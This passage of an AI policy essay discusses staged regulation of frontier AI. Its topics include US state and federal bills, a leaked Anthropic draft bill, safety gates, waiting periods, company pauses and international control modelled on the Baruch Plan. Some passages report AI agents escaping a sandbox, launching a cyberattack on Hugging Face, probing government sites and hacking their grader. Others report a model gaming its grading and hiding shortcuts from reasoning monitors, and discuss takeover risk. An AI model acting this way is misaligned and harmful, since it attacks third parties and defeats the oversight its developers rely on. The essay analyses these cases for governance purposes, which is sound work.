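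The state laws on frontier AI are similar so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two states, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as essentially a national framework. Londono's argument would become stronger if more states added their own requirements. Massachusetts is considering independent evaluations every four months, and Anthropic has broken with other technology companies over the proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

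The main federal bill would override state AI laws for a limited time. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June called the Great American AI Act and introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thinks the override would make it do more harm than good.

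Three years is a long time in AI development. Under the exponential model used earlier, a dangerous capability would have a 63 percent chance of appearing while the override is in force. Congress could amend the law in that time, but if it didn't, the states couldn't step in.

Some proposals also put federal preemption of state law too early in the sequence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an OpenAI plan for specifying this override in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else would depend on. Under such a plan, states could lose their rules before the federal ones worked.

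In June, Anthropic said that Congress shouldn't override state law unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the company's own framework, and that even then the override should cover only the specific safety functions in the federal law. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the summary that accompanied the framework, describes this limited override as "surgical".

### The bill that leaked in October

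On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe its terms, which differ from those of the June framework in several ways.

| | Framework, June | Draft bill, October |
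| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators who certify their independence, possibly with a licence | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Grounds for blocking | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
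| Who decides | An agency or a court, depending on the option | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| State laws | They stand unless the federal law is at least as strong | Congress overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| Later changes | An agency reviews who is covered and can update its guidance | The department can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |

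Safety advocates object first to the evaluators. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who criticized the Great American AI Act, expects that without licences, auditors will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill would let a laboratory pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

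The word "imminent" may matter even more. In June, Anthropic mentioned imminent risk as a reason to let an agency act before a court had ruled. In October, imminent risk became a condition for blocking a model at all. A model that could help design a pathogen might be dangerous for months before anyone used it to plan an attack, and by the time an attack was imminent, the developer might already have released the weights.

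The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

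Hashim also complains that only Congress could strengthen the rules later. That restriction is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own warning that fixed lists of requirements go wrong. Hashim does prefer the draft to the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its provisions on company security, AI that escapes containment and automated research.

Anthropic's first response, quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), was that the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, later gave a fuller reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes it at length and disputes it point by point. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

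Cimino said that some congressional offices had asked to see the framework as legislative text, and that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to rewrite the preemption wording so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. But he said some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't restrain regulation. The damage thresholds came from California law, and he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them.

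He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and that a court could act quickly, as courts already do for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answers that workplace hazards are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue afterwards.

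Cimino's worry about abuse is reasonable, and Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. Congress could satisfy both sides fairly well by allowing emergency orders that expire unless a court soon upholds them. Anthropic suggested this in June, so it could fix much of the draft by returning to its own framework.

On 7 December, Amodei said that he hadn't read the text. According to EconoTimes, he admitted that the team had gone beyond its task and that the language on preemption was too broad, but said that Anthropic's position on regulation hadn't changed. He plans to join the lobbying personally, though that may not be enough to win support for his ideas. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they met a chilly reception outside the company.

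### If AI comes to resemble nuclear material

Governments inspect aircraft before use because a failure can kill hundreds of people. Amodei thinks the most powerful AI may, "perhaps relatively soon", come to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. It would then threaten humanity, not just public safety. His example is severe biological risk, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. He says governments might then need more aggressive measures, but doesn't specify them in the essay.

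Taking the comparison with plutonium seriously would mean controlling AI models before their release. Even before anyone sells plutonium, governments guard it, keep count of it, and license the people who make and hold it. Similarly, an AI developer would need permission before training a model, and inspectors would have to know where every copy of the weights was. The power to block a release would not be enough, because thieves could steal an unreleased model or the developer could lose control of it inside the laboratory.

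The comparison fits AI imperfectly. Inspectors can track plutonium by measuring it, but someone can copy a model's weights in a few hours and leave the original in place. Licensing would therefore have to rely more on controlling computers and people than on counting stocks.

Amodei names no event that would begin this stage. He says that governments shouldn't get ahead of themselves, just as 2024 was too early for the rules he now recommends. The same reasoning put policy at least a year behind, and a year's delay at this stage could do much more harm. He does want governments to lay the foundations for a faster response, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds speed limits on self-improving AI to his principles for legislation.

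A legislature could prepare for the third stage by drafting the licensing law now and specifying what would bring it into effect. For example, the law could take effect when two independent evaluators find that a model would enable a novice to cause a pandemic and that they can reliably defeat its safeguards. The government would still need emergency powers while it set up the licensing system.

### Starting with a ban

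Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reject the whole sequence. In September 2026, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress hasn't passed. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

If nobody can say in advance which system will be dangerous, Amodei's answer is to collect evidence. Sanders and Casar can start from the same ignorance and conclude that the whole class of systems should be banned until someone can identify the dangerous ones. A ban is easier to reverse, because a later Congress could repeal it, whereas it may be impossible to undo the creation of a superintelligence. Officials also wouldn't have to prove in court that a disaster was imminent.

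What people would lose under the ban depends on its list of traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues in its title that the bill would reach systems people already use. If that is right, the ban would take away many useful products, most of which could never become superintelligent. If Congress shortened the list to avoid this, developers might get very close to superintelligence before their systems had any of the listed traits.

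In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. The ban would leave most current products alone, but someone would have to decide how much of a laboratory's research AI may do before the AI counts as improving itself. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that even people with inside access would find this hard to judge.

### What has to exist before each step

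The table gives the minimum that a government needs in place before each step.

| Step | Agency | Staff | Powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | An office that receives reports, and a prosecutor who enforces the law | A few engineers who can recognize an empty report | To demand documents, fine developers for false statements and protect whistleblowers |
| Independent testing | A body that licenses and rates evaluators | Evaluators for every covered developer, and government examiners who check their work | To give evaluators access to unreleased models and unredacted reports |
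| Blocking a release | An agency with a lead official for AI, and a court that can sit at short notice | Lawyers and technical experts who can present a case within days | To hold back or withdraw a model until a court has heard the case |
| Control like that of nuclear material | A licensing authority with secure facilities | Inspectors stationed at laboratories and data centres | To refuse permission for training, enter sites and secure the weights |
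| A ban | A department that decides which systems are illegal | Testers, investigators and prosecutors | To search data centres and shut down forbidden systems |

Every measure in the table after the first row requires people who can test a frontier model, and there are too few of them. This includes the ban, since prosecutors would need an expert to show that a system had one of the forbidden traits. Training evaluators should therefore come first, whichever of these laws a government eventually passes.

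California must set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to IAPP. The Illinois audits begin a year earlier, so the first auditors may start work before either state has an official list of who is fit to audit.

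## Tying technical safeguards to each rise in capability

An auditor can only check the safeguards a developer has built, and safeguards that worked for one model may fail for the next. A more capable model is a more tempting target for thieves and is harder for people to supervise. A roadmap can require developers to show that stronger safeguards work before each rise in capability. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training because they thought their safeguards weren't good enough, but each company made that judgment itself.

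### Five safeguards and how well they work

Developers have to secure the model weights before training starts. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the model's protections and run it on other computers, where the developer can't monitor it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic judged that its security wasn't good enough for its next generation of models.

Tests for dangerous abilities are further along, and the large companies run them routinely. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and includes testing by outsiders. It also covers "evaluation awareness" (a model's ability to recognise a test) and deliberate underperformance. The tests sometimes change what a company does. In August, OpenAI saw signs that the unreleased Astra might reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. This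 triggered stricter internal rules, according to 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Developers also need to see what a model is doing while it works. OpenAI's newer monitoring system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. 刘 reports that OpenAI estimates monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. If a company with a fixed number of chips monitored everything, monitoring would take up about a sixth of its capacity (20 units out of every 120), which is a large but bearable share. Whether 30 minutes is fast enough depends on how much damage an AI agent can do in that time, which changes with every model.

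Evidence of alignment is much weaker. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such behaviour, but that in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. The lack of sabotage is reassuring only if the model didn't detect that it was being tested.

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that a model can't help anyone build a pathogen, that monitors would catch it if it tried to escape, and that thieves can't steal its weights. These claims depend on the other safeguards, so the case can't be stronger than they are. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the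 science of risk assessment is so immature. He still wants governments to be able to block a model, because he thinks companies would be worse judges of their own work.

### Seeing what a model is thinking

The easiest way to find out why a model did something is to read its written reasoning. During one training run, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too, which made the reasoning less informative. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

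A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and training can encourage both. A safety team that counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. Dragan and Popa cite the result to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An outside evaluator who sees only the finished model can't easily tell whether its developer followed the same policy, so evaluators need access to the training process too.

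Written reasoning is also becoming less useful because models need it less. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that people can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites both findings to help explain why Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction.

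Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic's team used to focus on understanding a model's mechanisms completely by breaking the network into parts people could understand, but this proved difficult. The team now puts more effort into research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down. The researchers have had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. But Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

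Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on more practical problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). With two leading teams moving away from full understanding, a gate that requires it would probably stay closed for years. That may suit someone who wants a halt, but anyone else needs a gate that developers can pass with several kinds of partial evidence.

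### The Checklist

Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (September 2024) lists what a company like Anthropic, where he led a safety research group, would have to accomplish. The list is his personal best guess, and he warned that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. It has three chapters, divided by how the company's best models compare with transformative AI, which Bowman defines roughly as AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research.

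| Chapter | Best models | Security for the weights | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Preparation | Not yet transformative | By the end, keeps out all but the most sophisticated state attackers | Good enough to get useful research out of AI under supervision |
| 2. Making the AI systems do our homework | Transformative, but not dramatically superhuman | Withstands top-priority attacks by the most advanced states | Fully solved by the end, or replaced by another way to rule out a catastrophic loss of control |
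| 3. Life after transformative AI | Broadly superhuman | Extremely strong safeguards of every kind | No tasks left, if all has gone well |

Bowman expects most of the work to fall in the first chapter because the later safeguards take a long time to prepare. A company should have strong tests for each level of danger by the time its models reach the level below, and the tests should include a safety margin. He expects progress in the second chapter to become too fast for such margins, so developers would have to test after every nontrivial advance.

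He also proposes the "LeCun Test" for a company's written safety policy, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of such dangers. A policy passes if another company could adopt it, put someone in charge who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense, and still be safe, or at least fail in a way that is obvious to outsiders. A promise to resume training once "we are confident" fails, because a sceptic would already be confident.

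Bowman thinks a company could pass it only by deferring to respected outside organisations that judge its safety cases. He called the lack of such organisations the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't directly solve. Two years later, American legislators were still arguing about who should license these organisations. Bowman also foresaw that models would be able to reason strategically without writing their reasoning down, and so might influence the results of any test they recognised.

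Bowman wants the company to prepare its finances and staff for a pause of unknown length, in case adequate safeguards prove very hard to build. But he also says that staying close to the frontier, within strict safety rules, is perhaps the top priority in the first chapter, because safety researchers need access to the best models. A company that has spent years trying to keep up may find it hard to accept that it should pause and fall behind.

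The last chapter contains no checklist. Bowman hopes that by then legitimate public institutions will be making the main decisions and AI will handle any remaining safety research better than people could.

### The AI 2040 alignment roadmap

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap (2026), a rough draft that supplements the AI Futures Project's scenario, is more specific about when a company should stop. It is meant for the Plan C situation, in which a company whose leaders take the danger seriously is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals. It has four phases:

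1. **Preparation.** The company keeps scaling, which means making its models generally more capable. This phase lasts until AI roughly triples the labour going into AI research.
2. **Mitigation.** The company continues to scale, but treats its AIs as possible schemers. It monitors and restricts them while getting as much safety research out of them as it can.
3. **Pause.** The company stops scaling when its AIs become capable enough to take over all AI research and safety work, assuming people could trust them. It spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.
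4. **After the handover.** The AIs manage the development of their successors, using what remains of the lead.

The argument for waiting until the third phase to pause is that a pause produces more safety research when AI can do more of the work. Suppose AI makes safety researchers three times as productive now and ten times as productive a year later. A one-month pause would then produce three months' worth of research now, or ten months' worth a year later. This assumes that AI speeds up even the alignment work that people find hard to check, and that the company can control its AIs until the pause begins.

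The roadmap allows for stopping earlier or later when these assumptions fail.

| Stop earlier if | Keep scaling for longer if |
| --- | --- |
| The company can't control AIs that capable | The company can control smarter AIs, and safety research is waiting for better AI rather than for people to check the results |
| The lead is long enough for an early pause and a later one | There is strong evidence that somewhat smarter AIs won't scheme, but the preparations for a handover are unfinished |
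| Security is so poor that Chinese developers advance mainly by using leaked work, so slowing down slows them too | The company has a different way out in mind, such as using AI to enhance human intelligence |

The roadmap isn't strict even about the first exception. If control begins to fail early, the roadmap recommends that the company accept some danger and save its time for the handover, because rivals are close behind. Anyone who thinks AI could escape well before the third phase should reject this advice.

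The Checklist has a company pause only if its safeguards aren't ready, so a company with good enough evidence that they are might never have to. The roadmap normally has a company pause when its models reach a certain capability, however well things seem to be going. A planned pause is probably easier to carry out, because nobody has to admit a failure first. But the company has to notice that it has reached the threshold, and the roadmap predicts that companies will scale past it and let authority pass gradually to AI without ever deciding to.

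According to the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan, because a lead of a few months doesn't leave enough time.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were reactions to accidents and came long before any handover. In July, during a test of OpenAI's models, a swarm of AI agents launched a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

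OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and covered only reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release. Some of this work had already resumed when Altman announced the pause, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to the accidents, and Altman expected the delay to affect later releases but not the next one.

The new security measures soon failed. In September, agents escaped from a closed environment again, as Kahn (2026) described in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On 25 September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found keys that software developers use to get data from the Department of Education, though they collected only public information. In another, they took public information from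 the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models within hours. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

This was in effect a gate with no published standard and no outside judge. Some of the people 刘 quoted in August had already complained that they couldn't check OpenAI's work, and one wondered whether companies might start using safety to explain away disappointing training runs. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and the accidents were real, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a company had paused for safety or was using safety as an excuse. If OpenAI had published its conditions for restarting,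 an evaluator could have checked them.

The pauses at least showed that a leading company could stop some of its training at short notice. They came while many people in the industry were asking for a slowdown. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki had signed an open letter asking the government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer's pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively". President Trump, however, said in September that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

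### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

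He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers have plenty to study in today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

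He proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They need the government's help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
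3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with close attention to verification.

Evaluators come first because without them nobody could verify that a company was keeping its promise to slow down. This order is a sensible use of the dependency rule. Evaluators would also be useful even if the other steps failed.

On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American law:

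- **Risk assessments.** Developers assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company lets outsiders with employee-like access check that its safety practices are adequate and work as described.
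- **A speed limit.** Companies observe a waiting period before they use a new model to improve its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Capabilities advance only as fast as safety can keep up.

He would also let the government block internal training and use of a model, as well as its release. This goes well beyond the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October. He wants a federal statute to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" for state law, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Companies that obeyed the new law would still be liable for harm caused by their lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points.

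The waiting period is the most original of the five. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company couldn't use it to enhance future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes data-filtering code, as it has for years. At the other, models build their successors without any human understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous. A waiting period avoids having to decide exactly how much automation is too much.

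Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, and says the company may lengthen it later. He argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on the next one. He is also starting small because of competition. He estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he won't adopt the longer period without assurance that rivals will do the same.

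Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei says the company will extend it if the safeguards still aren't good enough in January. This makes the delay a gate, though Anthropic again decides when pretraining can begin.

When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement to a forum in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter asked whether it was a real pause. Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have anyway. The loss curve that Kaplan published four days later is consistent with this, since it includes a new internal model from November, but it doesn't show that the delay was a pretence. An embedded evaluator who had seen the original schedule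 could settle the question.

### How much time a waiting period buys

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that once full recursive self-improvement takes off, it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. The total delay is then

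6 × 14 = 84 days

He considers this optimistic, because six generations may be far too many and because he assumes that research stands still during each wait.

The second assumption matters a lot. Under Amodei's rule, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the rule to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, less than half of Häggström's figure.

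A simple formula helps to compare the proposals. If there are *n* generations, each waits *w* days, and research continues during the wait at a fraction *s* of its normal speed, then

delay = *n* × *w* × (1 − *s*)

With six generations, *s* = 0.65 reproduces Gould and Bostock's result for 60 days. The last column uses that value for all three waits.

| Wait for each model | Delay if research stops | Delay if research continues at 65% speed |
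| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 84 days | 29 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 126 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 189 days |

Either legal waiting period would reach or come close to Amodei's "extra year or two" if research stopped completely, but not if it continued at 65 percent speed. At that speed, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days for every model. The formula is crude. It gives 29 days for the shortest wait, while Gould and Bostock's more detailed model gives 37, so the figure for 90 days is only rough.

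Using the AI Futures Project's modelling, Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. These are all medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

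So a 90-day wait is better than a 60-day one, but only by weeks or a few months. An agency's power to extend the wait could matter more than its initial length. The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a new model. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027, while Amodei's legal version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under that version, a company could make a series of improvements that are each too small to count as significant, and never have to wait. To prevent this, legislators could require each model to be compared with the last one that completed a waiting period.

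A waiting period would also let outside evaluators test the new model before it influenced its successors, and 60 days would give them much more time than 14. Lifland sees some value even in Anthropic's short version, because it lets the company practise. He would still prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow research with older models as well.

### Whether a company should slow down alone

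Häggström's main complaint is that people on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. In the online debate, his side is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against the idea, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have replied to him.

Amodei believes that a careful company at the front makes the whole industry safer, because job candidates and customers reward good practices and other companies then copy them. He calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic would have less influence if it fell behind, so by this reasoning 84 days, most of a three-month lead, is a lot to give up. It seems trivial to someone who thinks alignment will take many years. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race to superintelligence by taking part, and that even its best practices are woefully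 inadequate.

A commenter under StanislavKrym's post put the case for continuing in numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But this leaves out the chance that stopping would persuade others to stop. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and suppose that a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. Stopping is better if

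0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) > 0.80

which requires *q* to be above about 57 percent. If Anthropic thought its rivals were nearly as safe as itself, with a 75 percent chance of a good outcome, *q* would only have to be above 25 percent. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much safer a company believes it is than its competitors, and every company has an incentive to flatter itself about that.

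The AI Futures Project's advice also depends on who is slowing down. In its roadmap, the project advises a company with a short lead to save the pause for later, when AI can help most. But Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

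## Building international institutions step by step

An agreement between the United States and China would have to settle which country gives something up first. A legislature can decide the order of measures within one country, but nobody can do that for two rivals, and the one that moves first may end up worse off if the other backs out. American and Soviet diplomats ran into this problem in 1946, when they tried to put atomic energy under international control.

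### The Baruch Plan

Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* reproduces the speech that Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, gave to a new UN commission on 14 June 1946. He proposed an international authority that would run any atomic work that could lead to weapons, and license and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was in "effective operation", according to an Australian diplomatic document, *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*.

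Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. A UN committee would oversee the agreement, each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Washington wanted agreement on control before it reduced its arsenal, while Moscow wanted a ban before any serious negotiation.

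Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this period for lessons about technologies such as AI. They point out that Baruch's first step was a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and atomic facilities while American factories went on producing bombs. The United States could then have abandoned the plan, kept the information and lost almost nothing. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

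The Soviet sequence was just as bad for the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs before inspectors could tell whether the Soviet Union was building any. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945. The United States had also reduced its army after the war and relied on the bomb to deter an invasion of Western Europe. President Truman refused to give up American weapons without guarantees against a Soviet bomb, as Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts.

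The usual remedy is for rivals to take turns. Suppose each side has to give up 100 units of military advantage. A country that gives up everything first could lose all 100 if its rival backs out. If the two alternate in steps of 5, neither is ever more than 5 units behind. A country that backs out also forgoes whatever it would have gained from the remaining steps, so it has reason to continue as long as

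*V* > *g*

where *g* is what it gains by stopping after the other side has moved, and *V* is the value to it of everything still to come. Small steps keep *g* low. But *V* shrinks as the process nears its end, so countries will be most tempted to skip the last steps, unless the agreement keeps benefiting its members afterwards.

Information is harder to divide into stages. The United States could have dismantled its bombs in batches and rebuilt them if the Soviet Union cheated, but the Soviets couldn't have taken back a map of their uranium mines after sharing it. Any inspection thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet project would also have revealed targets for American bombers. The two sides would also have had to agree on what each step was worth, which Zaidi and Dafoe think is especially difficult when rivals disagree about how strong they are.

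An earlier American plan, on which Baruch based his own, tried to make a collapse of international control less dangerous. The international authority would have spread its reactors and factories among several countries, so that no single country would be left with most of them. This doesn't solve the problem of who goes first, but it makes misjudging a partner less dangerous.

The Soviet position did shift slightly in November 1946, when Stalin approved adding permanent international inspection, within the Security Council system, to the Soviet proposal, according to cables described in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. His foreign minister had suggested it because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving out control. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

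The UN commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none on 31 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*. The first Soviet atomic test followed in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have made much difference. Stalin wanted a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. A clever order of steps can't do much for governments that don't want an agreement, though it can protect two that want one but don't trust each other.

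The balance of power is more favourable for AI. The United States and China are much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe think a fair bargain would have been easier to find then if the two powers had been about equally strong. Other conditions are worse. Private companies develop AI and profit from it. Also, nobody has found a point at which more capable AI stops being useful, whereas a country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs.

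### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has written a treaty for AI with this history in mind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out fifteen articles with notes on precedents from arms control, and Scher and colleagues presented the main argument at a conference in 2026. They want to prevent superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades, and let people go on using existing AI. The main provisions are:

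- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers need approval and monitoring for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and can train smaller models freely.
- Owners must register any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. They exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars.
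- An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs the agreement, and a technical body runs the inspections.
- Members restrict chip exports to outsiders and can impose sanctions on violators. As a last resort, they can use limited military force to stop a project.

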